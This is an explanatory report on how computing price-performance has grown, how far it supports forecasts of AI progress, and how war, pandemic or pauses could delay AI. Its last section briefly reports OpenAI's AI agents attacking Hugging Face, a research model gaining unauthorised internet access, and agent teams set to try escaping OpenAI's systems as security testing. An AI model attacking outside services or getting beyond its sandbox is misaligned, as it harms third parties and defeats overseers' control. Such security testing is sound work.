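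The author is right that measuring a single technology late in its life will underestimate long-run growth. A study of vacuum tubes in their last decade would have missed the transistor. But the argument depends on a successor arriving on time. The claim that exponential forecasts would always have been too low is also wrong for the decade after 1975, when growth slowed.

A commenter who had designed chips replied that hundredfold gains were taking longer. By this account, the best available price-performance improved a hundredfold in the six years to 2003, then in the nine years to 2012, and then in the 11 years to 2023. Those are doubling times of 0.9, 1.4 and 1.7 years, so growth was slowing.

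The post's table also mixes precisions. It compares Nvidia's RTX 4090, a consumer card, with AI chips at 8 bits, but lists the card's speed for longer numbers. Another commenter put the card's 8-bit speed at eight times the listed figure, a difference of three doublings.

If the post's accelerating trend had continued, a dollar would have bought at least 4.4 times as much computing in 2025 as in 2023. By Epoch AI's figures, it bought about 2.3 times as much. A buyer who also moved from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic would have gained twice that, enough to match the trend, but only if an operation on a 4-bit number counts as much as one on an 8-bit number.

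Commenters also raised physical limits. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and one commenter thought that a reliable machine would need over 100 times that much. Current chips are still far from this limit. Rahman's figures imply that an H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for a 16-bit operation. If each operation erased 1,000 bits, efficiency could still improve more than a thousandfold before reaching the commenter's threshold. At a doubling every 2.6 years, that would take nearly 30 years.

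The author replied that price matters more than physics, since mass production can make chips cheaper even if they get no faster. Another commenter added that Nvidia's profit margins were so high that prices could fall tenfold. The company's accounts, which a third commenter looked up, show that its margins were too small for that. In the year to January 2024, Nvidia had revenue of $61 billion, paid $17 billion to make and deliver its products, and spent $9 billion on research. Its operating profit was $33 billion. If it had given up all that profit, its customers would have got about 2.2 times as much computing per dollar, a one-time gain equal to about two years of progress. So far, the price of its GPUs has risen with each generation.

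### More expensive factories and more researchers

Keeping up the pace has also become more expensive. By Rock's law, an old industry rule of thumb, the cost of a new chip factory doubles every four years, so the cost per transistor falls only if density grows faster than that. If density doubles every two years and a factory processes the same number of wafers, the factory cost per transistor halves every four years. If density doubles only every three years, halving the cost takes 12 years. The rule is rough, but it implies that a modest slowdown in shrinking can greatly slow the fall in costs.

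The newest machines for printing circuits cost more than $300 million each. In March 2025 TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona to $165 billion, for six factories, two packaging plants and a research centre. Few companies can afford this, and only TSMC, Samsung and Intel now make the most advanced chips, down from more than 20 firms in the early 2000s. If each of the three has an independent 30 percent chance of failing at the next step, the chance that all of them fail is 2.7 percent. Competition therefore protects the trend less than it did when there were more firms.

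The number of researchers has grown as well. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb divided the growth rate of transistor counts by the research effort behind it. Growth stayed near 35 percent a year from 1971 to 2014, but the effort needed to sustain it rose 18-fold, so each researcher's contribution to the growth rate halved about every ten years. At 2014 productivity, the research effort of 1971 would have produced growth of only about 2 percent a year.

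Research effort increased by a factor of 18, but the growth rate of transistor counts did not rise. This is a problem for Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, whose equations make the growth rate rise in proportion to spending. Further progress must have become harder at nearly the same pace as research effort grew. Better design tools probably helped, but not enough to offset the added difficulty.

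Company accounts suggest that research still takes a large share of chip companies' revenue. The same commenter on the LessWrong post found that Intel spent about 8 percent of its revenue on research in 1997, while AMD spent about 26 percent in 2023. The comparison is loose because AMD pays other firms to manufacture its chips.

### New hardware or a new measure

Kurzweil's theory predicts that a new technology will take over when an old one reaches its limits, and AI chips partly fit that prediction. When constant-power shrinking ended, designers found another way to get more computing from silicon for training neural networks. Epoch AI's doubling time of 1.7 years, which excludes gains from switching to shorter numbers, is close to the average of a year and a half since 1939.

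But earlier changes of technology helped almost everyone who used computers. A transistor machine could do any job that a vacuum-tube machine could, only faster and more cheaply. AI chips are much faster only at work that programs can split into many similar calculations. For businesses that run ordinary software on ordinary processors, computing improved more slowly after 2005, and AI chips did not change that.

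AI users don't get the whole measured gain either. Epoch AI (2023) estimates that AI training uses between 20 and 70 percent of a chip's peak speed, partly because data doesn't reach the processor fast enough. On Nvidia's GPUs, data transfer speed between memory and processor has doubled only every 3.4 years. Price-performance based on peak speed can therefore rise faster than the useful work a dollar buys.

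Numbers can also be shortened only so far. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and two more would leave a single bit. Even if neural networks could work with numbers that short, the two doublings gained would equal less than three and a half years of progress at Epoch AI's rate.

A chart that runs from the calculators of 1939 to today's AI chips barely shows the slowdown, because it switches in its last years from general-purpose processors to chips built mainly for neural networks.

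## What the computing trend says about AI progress

Since at least the 1980s, forecasters have used the falling price of computing to predict when machines will match people. The inference has four steps:

1. Chips get cheaper, so a dollar buys more calculation every year.
2. AI developers use the extra calculation.
3. More calculation makes AI systems more capable.
4. At some amount of calculation the systems match people, and the curve gives the date.

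The record since 1939 bears directly on only one item in this list, the price of chips. It covers processors better than memory, which AI systems also need in large amounts. Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber found in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* that computations per dollar kept growing exponentially after clock speeds stalled, but that memory fell behind. Manufacturers quadrupled the capacity of a DRAM chip every three years for two decades, doubled it every two years from 1998, and doubled it only once between 2006 and 2010.

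Developers' budgets determine whether they use the extra computation. The evidence on whether it makes AI more capable comes from experience, most of it recent. When AI reaches human-level intelligence depends on how much computation that requires, which early forecasters estimated by looking at the brain.

### Comparisons with the brain

In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), Moravec estimated that a computer would need about 1,000 MIPS to do the work of the human retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he put the whole brain at 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s.

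Computers have reached the speed Moravec predicted for a $1,000 machine. By Kurzweil's figures, $1,000 worth of Google's 2023 chip performs 1.3 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second, although these are simpler than the instructions Moravec had in mind. But Moravec's comparison covers only running an intelligent program, and most of the difficulty turned out to be in producing one. Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Epoch AI. $1,000 worth of the Google chip would need about 120,000 years to do that much computation.

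Kurzweil used higher figures, about 10¹⁶ calculations per second for one brain and 10²⁶ for all living people. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the forecast he based on them. He expected that in the early 2030s $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world would spend a trillion dollars a year on computing. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so each year's new machines would add 10²⁶ calculations per second, as much as all human brains together. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and a year's new machines would have a billion times the computing capacity of all human brains. Kurzweil called this the singularity and dated it to 2045.

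AI Impacts found several gaps in the argument. It is unclear why exceeding all human brains a billionfold would transform the world when matching them in the early 2030s would not. Kurzweil accepted that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient". He expected software to keep up because brain scanners were doubling their resolution every year, but he did not compare the pace of software with that of hardware or estimate how many years the software would take.

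Hardware is a few years behind Kurzweil's schedule. At the 16-month doubling time in his later data, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in about 2035. He has still kept the date of 2045. In an October 2025 lecture, he said that by then people would have merged with AI and their intelligence would "expand a millionfold", according to MIT SHASS's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025).

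Kurzweil's best-known date is 2029. He bet that by then a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. That date is three years away and looks much less bold than it did in 2005. But AI developers took a different route from the one he described. They trained neural networks on huge amounts of text without first working out how the brain works, and they paid far more than $1,000 for the hardware. Even if a computer does pass in 2029, much of Kurzweil's reasoning will have been wrong.

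### Cotra's model of 2020

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, built a much more careful version of the inference in a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020). She asked when a developer could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used comparisons to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system with the AI methods of 2020. The table gives the rounded medians from Epoch AI's summary.

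| Comparison | Operations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| A brain-sized neural network that gets feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| The same network, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| The same network, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
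| All the brains in evolutionary history | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that all six are too low. "Feedback" here means how much experience it takes to tell whether a change made the network better or worse.

Cotra then estimated when someone could pay for so much calculation. She assumed its price would halve every 2.5 years for 50 years, a millionfold drop, and then level off. After 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1 percent of the richest country's GDP. Every two to three years, better algorithms would halve the calculation needed. These assumptions gave a median date of 2052, which she rounded to 2050, and about an 8 percent chance before 2030.

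The hardware assumption has held up well. If the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, as assumed, a dollar buys 32 percent more of it each year. Epoch AI later estimated 35 percent, and its figure for 2023 to 2025 is 49 percent. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, identifies algorithmic progress as the largest error. It draws on a report card by John Crox, who compared the forecasts with Epoch AI's data. Cotra had expected algorithms to become 1.3 times as efficient each year, but they became about 3 times as efficient. Effective compute, which is the amount of computation used multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the forecast 3.6-fold.

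The effect of each error is easy to work out for a target of 10³⁵ operations, about a trillion times the 10²³ used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

| Assumption | Growth of effective compute per year | Years to reach the target |
|---|---|---|
| As forecast in 2020 | 3.6-fold | 21.6 |
| With chips improving 49 percent a year, not 32 | 4.1-fold | 19.7 |
| With algorithms improving threefold, not 1.3-fold | 8.3-fold | 13.1 |
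| As measured | 10.7-fold | 11.7 |

Correcting Cotra's estimate of chip prices moves her forecast date by about two years, and correcting her estimate of algorithmic progress moves it by more than eight. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other component. The assumption that Moore's law would continue turned out to matter little for dates in the next two decades, although the blogger Nostalgebraist argued that her whole model depended on it.

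Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that Cotra treated the halving time of prices as one fixed number. This criticism fits the history of computing better. Nordhaus's rates for individual decades imply halving times from 0.9 to 3.2 years, so a range would have been more realistic.

The amount of computation needed remains very uncertain. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* notes that Cotra's estimates span more than 20 powers of ten, and expresses doubt that the exercise should narrow anyone's uncertainty by much. Computing would take 36 years to grow by 20 powers of ten at the rate she expected but only 19 at the measured rate, so faster growth makes the choice of estimate less important.

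Cotra's forecast of 2050 has not been proven wrong, because transformative AI as she defines it has not yet arrived. Astral Codex Ten judges the date implausible mainly because current forecasts are earlier. Cotra moved her forecast to 2040 in 2022, and Crox got 2030 by putting Epoch AI's growth rates into a 2023 update of her model. These newer forecasts are not independent evidence against 2050, since many of them rely on the same measured growth in effective compute.

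### Who pays for the growth in training compute

Training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's figures of November 2026, with a 90 percent interval of four- to sixfold. Epoch AI also found that the cost of training grew 3.5-fold a year and the length of training runs 1.4-fold. Part of the increase in cost paid for the longer runs. If a run that lasts twice as long costs twice as much, the cost per day of training grew 2.5-fold a year (3.5 ÷ 1.4).

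Growth factors multiply, so the fair way to calculate each one's share of the total growth is to divide its logarithm by the logarithm of the total. For chips, that share is ln 1.49 ÷ ln 5, or about 25%.

| Source of growth | Yearly factor | Share of the fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| More calculation per dollar | 1.49 | 25% |
| Longer runs | 1.4 | 21% |
| More spending per day of training | 2.5 | 57% |

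The shares add up to 103 percent because the estimates come from different data. The factor of 1.49 covers only 2023 to 2025. With the older estimate of 1.35, the share due to cheaper chips falls to 19 percent.

Epoch AI splits the growth using the number of chips instead of dollars. Since 2018, the speed of each chip has grown 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips per training run 1.69-fold and the length of runs 1.53-fold. Faster chips therefore account for 27 percent of the growth. But faster chips can also cost more. Nvidia's GB300 has about 200 times the performance of the P100 of 2016 but costs 5.5 times as much after inflation, so Epoch AI calculates that performance per dollar has grown about 37-fold.

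Spending also accounts for most of the growth over longer periods. AlexNet, the image classifier that helped start the deep learning boom in 2012, took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations to train, according to Epoch AI. Thirteen years later, Grok 4 took a billion times as many. Over those 13 years, Kurzweil's long-run rate of 58 percent a year would have multiplied the computing a dollar buys by about 350. Bigger budgets and longer runs must account for most of the remaining factor of three million. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) likewise attributes the growth mainly to larger machines, which now contain more than 100,000 AI chips, cost billions of dollars and use as much power as a medium-sized city.

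Training compute has grown partly because budgets and run lengths have grown, so the 80-year record of price-performance alone doesn't show that training compute will keep growing at its current rate. If budgets and run lengths stopped growing and chips kept improving at 49 percent a year, a tenfold increase in training compute would take nearly six years, compared with less than a year and a half now.

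Run lengths will probably stop growing soon. Suppose a team must finish by a fixed date, and a run keeps the chips and methods it started with. A longer run has more time to calculate but has to start earlier, with worse chips and methods. If L is the length of the run and g the logarithmic growth rate of chips and algorithms together, then:

- useful output is proportional to L × e^(−gL)
- output is highest when L = 1 ÷ g

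If algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40. The best length for a run is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, the same limit Epoch AI gives. Epoch AI expects the leading runs to reach that limit in about May 2027, with a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold growth would slow to 3.6-fold unless developers added chips even faster.

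Budgets also have limits. Epoch AI says the trends appear set to continue through 2030, which would multiply the cost of a leading run by about 150 in four years. At that rate, a developer that now spends $1 billion on a run would reach Cotra's ceiling of 1 percent of American GDP, roughly $300 billion, in four and a half years. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. This is slower than the growth of the largest runs, so they need a rising share of the world's chips.

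### What ten times more computing buys

To find out what the extra calculation is worth, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, studied five fields where performance has a clear score. They fitted the same line in each:

- performance = a + b × log₁₀(computing power)

Here b is the gain from ten times more computing.

| Field | Gain from ten times more computing | Share of variation explained | Observations |
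|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | Error falls by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 94% | 22 |
| Predicting the shapes of proteins | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% | 5 |
| BP's offshore oil exploration | Success rate rises by 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

In every field, computing power had to grow exponentially to produce steady, linear gains. In chess, for example, if each player has ten possible moves per turn, looking four moves ahead means checking 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means checking a million, or 100 times as many. In weather forecasting, doubling a model's resolution in all three dimensions takes eight times as much calculation.

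The shares in the table probably overstate computing's contribution. Computers and algorithms both improved, so a regression on computing power can attribute programmers' achievements to hardware. Thompson and colleagues defend the claim that computing power caused the gains by pointing to experiments within the fields, such as giving a weather model twice as long to run. But they also cite a study that found a modern chess program running on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at Garry Kasparov's level. IBM's Deep Blue used far more computing power to beat him several years later. The oil result comes from one company, after the researchers excluded three others for poor or sparse data, and a 43-point rise cannot be repeated many times because a success rate cannot exceed 100%.

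The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, while training compute grew fivefold a year. That is about 20 points for each tenfold increase in compute. According to Epoch AI, models that do not reason step by step before answering have gained only 6 points a year, or about 9 points per tenfold increase at the same growth in compute. The change in method therefore seems to have more than doubled the gain from the same growth in training compute, which could not have been predicted from hardware prices.

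Whether such gains count as linear also depends on the scale. Elo ratings are logarithmic, since a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A gain of 242 points multiplies a player's odds by four, so a chess program's odds against a fixed opponent do grow exponentially when its computing power does. Similarly, a small, steady rise on the AI index can accompany very rapid growth in revenue. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, found that the leading AI company's revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the index.

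### Better algorithms

Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year, with a wide interval of two- to sixfold. Cotra had relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet's accuracy had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could aim directly at that one simple test. But according to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that progress varies tenfold with the difficulty of the task and is faster on hard tasks, where researchers have not yet found the easy improvements.

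Training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, so effective compute grows 15-fold. Cheaper chips account for about a seventh of that growth on a log scale (ln 1.49 ÷ ln 15). If chips stopped getting cheaper and nothing else changed, effective compute would still grow tenfold a year. To keep training compute growing fivefold, developers would have to raise their budgets faster. Algorithmic progress also depends partly on hardware, because researchers need computing power to test new methods.

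The price of using AI shows the same pattern. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of performance on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics fell five- to tenfold a year. If gains in chip performance per dollar were fully reflected in that price, they would explain between a sixth and a quarter of the fall. Better algorithms, smaller models and competition presumably explain the rest. Estimates of the yearly fall vary with the test, from 9-fold to 900-fold in Epoch AI's data.

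The best AI is not necessarily getting cheaper, even though these prices are falling. Gundlach and colleagues also found that much of the progress on advanced tests required more expensive models. Spending contributes both to what the leading systems can do and to how developers train them.

### METR's task lengths

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, tracks an exponential trend in what AI models can do. It records how long skilled people take to do various tasks, most of them in software, and estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. This "time horizon" rose from about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025.

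METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) shows how much the growth rate depends on where the trend line starts. The last column shows how long it would take to go from 16-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month (167 hours).

| Years fitted | Doubling time | From 16 hours to a working month |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 22 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 15 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 10 months |

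Jurvetson's warning that one can tell any story by choosing segments of the data applies more strongly to AI progress than to computing. Nordhaus had well over a century of computing data and still could not explain why growth slowed in the 1970s. METR has seven years of AI data, too few to distinguish a lasting acceleration from a temporary one.

The choice of years has already changed forecasts. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) used a doubling time of 170 days and calculated that AI would do month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability in four years. With a doubling time of 89 days, the same calculation gives about two years. The post expresses little confidence in extrapolating for four years, partly because growth in computing would probably start to slow near the end of that period.

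The tests are also too short for the strongest models. In May 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more and warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. METR can link new tasks to the old ones, as researchers did with speed tests for computers, but people must first spend days or weeks on each new task to establish how long it takes.

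### Current forecasts

The table sets out the latest forecasts with the two historical ones. "Superforecasters" are people with very good records in forecasting tournaments.

| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | A computer passes the Turing test | By 2029 |
| Cotra, 2020 | AI changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did | Median 2050 |
| AI Futures Project, mid-2026 (Brendan Halstead) | AI can replace a leading AI company's programmers | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
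| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | The first general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | AI outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | Median 2047, if it happens before 2100 |

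The AI Futures Project relies on extrapolation most heavily. Its forecasters project three trends: how much AI speeds up programming, the revenue of the leading AI company, and METR's time horizons. They give the most weight to the first, because nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to replace programmers. In the simplest version of their method, the speed-up minus one doubles at a constant rate:

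- months to go = doubling time × log₂((speed-up needed − 1) ÷ (speed-up today − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, estimates that AI makes programmers at the leading companies twice as fast today, that they would need to be 20 times as fast for the event to occur, and that the doubling time is five months. That gives 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which would put the event in spring 2028. The result depends heavily on today's speed-up. In an internal survey, Anthropic's staff estimated their own at about fourfold, which would bring the date forward to autumn 2027. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, from a METR study, is 4 percent, which would push the date back to spring 2030.

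All three trends give similar dates, which Kokotajlo takes as a reason for more confidence. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for each trend and fed them into one model of effective compute. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters' existing views may have subconsciously biased them. Halstead thought the model's probabilities of 70 and nearly 90 percent were overconfident and lowered them to the figures in the table.

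Metaculus, a forecasting website, combines the predictions of well over a thousand people on each question. They can use any evidence they like, so nobody can say how much of the result comes from extending trends. The site's dates for the weaker and the general AI system are four years apart, partly because the definitions differ. The weaker system has to pass a form of the Turing test and several exams, and the general one also has to assemble a model car.

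The Forecasting Research Institute's survey also relies on judgement, but its dates are much later. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that such AI would exist before 2100. The median date, assuming it does, was 2050, which implies roughly a 40 percent chance by then. Such AI is a far more demanding milestone than automating programming, but that difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap of about 20 years. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in how far people trust current trends to continue.

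Over the short period checked so far, forecasts that extended the trends have been somewhat too fast, and expert forecasts have been too slow. The AI Futures Project graded its own earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, and found that events were moving at about 70 to 90 percent of the predicted speed. The Forecasting Research Institute said in 2026 that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

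The extrapolations also leave out wars, disasters and political decisions. Epoch AI's summary lists outside events among the omissions in Cotra's report, and the AI Futures Project now says its dates assume AI development goes as fast as technically feasible.

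## How far could a future war, pandemic or deliberate pause set AI back?

The pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2026 set AI back by a few weeks at most. A war that destroyed Taiwan's chip plants could set it back by several years, because nobody could replace the plants quickly. A lasting fall in the growth rate of computing could delay AI even longer, although the slowdown would not look disastrous in any single year.

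### A few suppliers

Far fewer plants can make AI chips than could make the radio tubes in ENIAC. Most of the best chips come from TSMC, whose main plants are less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese coast, according to Infobae's *Taiwán, NVIDIA y el futuro de la IA* (2026).

Published figures for Taiwan's share range from under half to over 90 percent because they measure different things. The table also covers extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits.

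| What is counted | Producer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity for making chips under contract, 2023 | Taiwan | 46% |
| Capacity for the 16-nanometre class and smaller, 2023 | Taiwan | 68% |
| Capacity that uses EUV machines, 2023 | Taiwan | 80% |
| Revenue from contract chipmaking, second quarter of 2026 | TSMC | 72.5% |
| The most advanced chips, 2026 | TSMC | Over 90% |
| EUV machines | ASML, Netherlands | All |
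| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Nearly all |

Van Gerven's *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge* reports the capacity figures, which come from TrendForce. Focus Taiwan reports the revenue share, a record for TSMC, and Klingler-Vidra's *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (2026) gives the figure for the most advanced chips. TSMC makes some of those in Arizona, so Taiwan's share is slightly lower. Taiwan does not make most of the world's chips, as TaiwanPlus' *Taiwan's Chip Industry by the Numbers* points out. Infobae also says Taiwan produces more than 70 percent of the world's wafers, but that figure is probably TSMC's share of revenue.

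New factories are slowly reducing this dependence. In 2023 TrendForce expected Taiwan's share of chips of 7 nanometres and below to fall from 80 percent to 66 percent by 2026, according to the Taipei Times (2023). It expected Taiwan's share of the wider 16-nanometre class to fall to 60 percent by 2027, and the American share to rise from 12 to 17 percent. TSMC and Samsung would own more than half of that American capacity. TSMC has since promised five more factories in Arizona, but its most advanced research and trial production remain in Taiwan, according to Haver Analytics. If war cut the island off, the Arizona factories could keep making existing designs, but TSMC would have trouble developing the next generation.

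The other two suppliers in the chain are outside Taiwan. SK Hynix, a South Korean company, made more than half of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025. A war might leave its plants untouched, but TSMC joins most of this memory to AI processors in Taiwan. ASML would matter most after a war, when any destroyed EUV machines would need replacing. It delivers about 50 a year, so replacing 150 would take its entire output for three years.

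### What a Taiwan crisis would do to chip supply

The best-known estimates of the damage from a conflict over Taiwan measure lost income rather than lost chips. In 2024 Bloomberg Economics modelled two scenarios, described in The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*: a Chinese invasion that draws the United States into a local conflict, and a blockade that cuts Taiwan off from all trade. The models combine the loss of chips with disrupted shipping, sanctions, tariffs and falling financial markets. According to The Columbian, they estimate the effect on supply chains using trade data from 2018, before the AI boom.

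In the blockade scenario, world GDP would fall by 5 percent, China's by 8.9 percent and America's by 3.3 percent, according to Responsible Statecraft. In February 2026, Bloomberg Economics updated its estimate for a war, which it said would cost the world $10.6 trillion, or 9.6 percent of GDP. Strategic Analysis Australia's *What a Taiwan war would mean* gives the losses as 40 percent for Taiwan, 11 percent for China and 6.6 percent for the United States.

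Vision of Humanity, the website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, gives a similar figure of $10 trillion for a war but only $2.7 trillion for a blockade, about half of what Bloomberg's 5 percent implies. Rhodium Group, a research firm, counts only the yearly business that a blockade would put at risk, leaving out sanctions and military escalation. It calls its estimate "conservative and partial".

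The setback to AI would depend mainly on how many chips still arrived. Taiwan News cites the Bloomberg columnist Karishma Vaswani, who thinks a crisis could cut off about 90 percent of advanced chips. Chips already in data centres elsewhere would keep working, so computing capacity would grow more slowly rather than shrink. Epoch AI found that AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that pace, a year of deliveries held at the current rate would add about 96 percent to the world's stock (ln 2.6 = 0.96). A tenth of those deliveries would add about 10 percent. The stock normally grows that much in five weeks, so a year-long blockade would set capacity back by about 11 months.

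How long the shortage lasted would depend mainly on whether the plants survived. After the 1999 earthquake, most plants at Hsinchu were running almost normally within weeks. Plants left undamaged by a blockade might also restart fairly quickly once Taiwan could again import their fuel and materials. Replacing destroyed plants would take years. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, with help from experienced engineers in Taiwan. If it took five years to restore the old output and the rest of the world added nothing, AI capacity would be about four and a half years behind. Expansion in the United States, South Korea and Japan would shorten that delay.

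A blockade is more likely than an invasion because it carries less immediate military risk, according to the analysis reported by Taiwan News. Fox News (2026) describes how China could copy Iran's disruption of the Strait of Hormuz to put pressure on Taiwan without landing troops. But a blockade would also hurt China, which gets up to 60 percent of its imported chips from Taiwan, according to Responsible Statecraft. In *The Chain of Peace*, Pham and Scholten (2026) raise the possibility that dependence on ASML's machines could deter a war. American export controls weaken this kind of deterrence by cutting China off from the best chips, which leaves it with less to lose.

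Another pandemic would probably do less damage than a war, because it would leave factories standing. Covid-19 made buyers wait longer for chips, but new generations of chips mostly arrived on time. A deadlier disease that kept TSMC's engineers at home for three months would stop most of the world's advanced chip production at once, which Covid-19 never did. Even then, AI capacity would fall just under three months behind if the plants restarted at their old output.

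### Turning a loss into a delay

The length of a delay depends on how fast the affected quantity was growing. If g is the logarithmic growth rate before the shock and growth later resumes at that rate, then:

- delay from a one-time loss = ln(factor lost) ÷ g

If price-performance doubles every two years, a lasting halving sets it back two years. Training compute grows about fivefold a year, so halving it sets it back only ln 2 ÷ ln 5 = 0.43 years, or about five months. A lasting doubling of chip prices would therefore set an ordinary buyer back two years but a leading AI developer only about five months, provided the developer's budget kept growing as before.

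A fall in the growth rate is different because the delay keeps getting longer. If a goal was T years away and growth slows from g to g′, then:

- delay from slower growth = T × (g ÷ g′ − 1)

The table shows how long training compute would take to grow tenfold and a thousandfold.

| What happens | Tenfold | Thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Growth continues at fivefold a year | 1.4 years | 4.3 years |
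| Training compute halves once | 1.9 years | 4.7 years |
| Growth stops for a year | 2.4 years | 5.3 years |
| The logarithmic growth rate halves for good | 2.9 years | 8.6 years |
| Only chips improve, by 49 percent a year | 5.8 years | 17.3 years |

Halving the growth rate delays the thousandfold goal by 4.3 years, ten times as long as a one-time halving of training compute does. Anything that permanently slows investment is therefore a greater concern for forecasters than a single bad year.

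Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what slower growth would do to AI's abilities, measured by METR's time horizons. They started from two relationships:

- time horizon = F(A × C)
- yearly gain in A is proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ

C is the computation used for training, E is the computation used for experiments, and A is the efficiency of algorithms. F is an unknown function, β sets how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ sets how much experiments help. In the long run, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Time horizons and computing both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues show that, if this reflects a stable relationship, the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to that of computing, so halving the growth rate of computing would halve that of time horizons.

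They checked part of this on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, which come in several sizes trained by the same methods. A single slope for training compute explained 91 percent of the variation in time horizon within the families, and 95 percent when they replaced each model's training compute with the least compute that could have reached the same prediction error. They don't consider this result decisive, because it covers only two families and the gains seemed to level off for the largest models.

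Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, the model predicts that AI would complete month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. It would reach 80 percent reliability seven years later than if the trend continued. Harder goals are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown.

Progress since then has made the first of these delays look too long. METR measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours in spring 2026. Even at the seven-month doubling time the study used, AI would reach month-long tasks in spring 2028, about when the slowdown begins. The 80 percent goal is further away, so a slowdown could still delay it substantially.

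The model also assumes that computing power, not researchers, limits the search for better algorithms. If AI systems could improve algorithms ever faster on existing chips, a slowdown in hardware would matter much less.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused training twice. In August it announced a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, models learn by trial and error. OpenAI said it needed the time to strengthen its monitoring and research environments. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) linked the halt to July's attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

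OpenAI paused training again in September after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Training resumed after 11 days, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its systems, and they found previously unknown flaws, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

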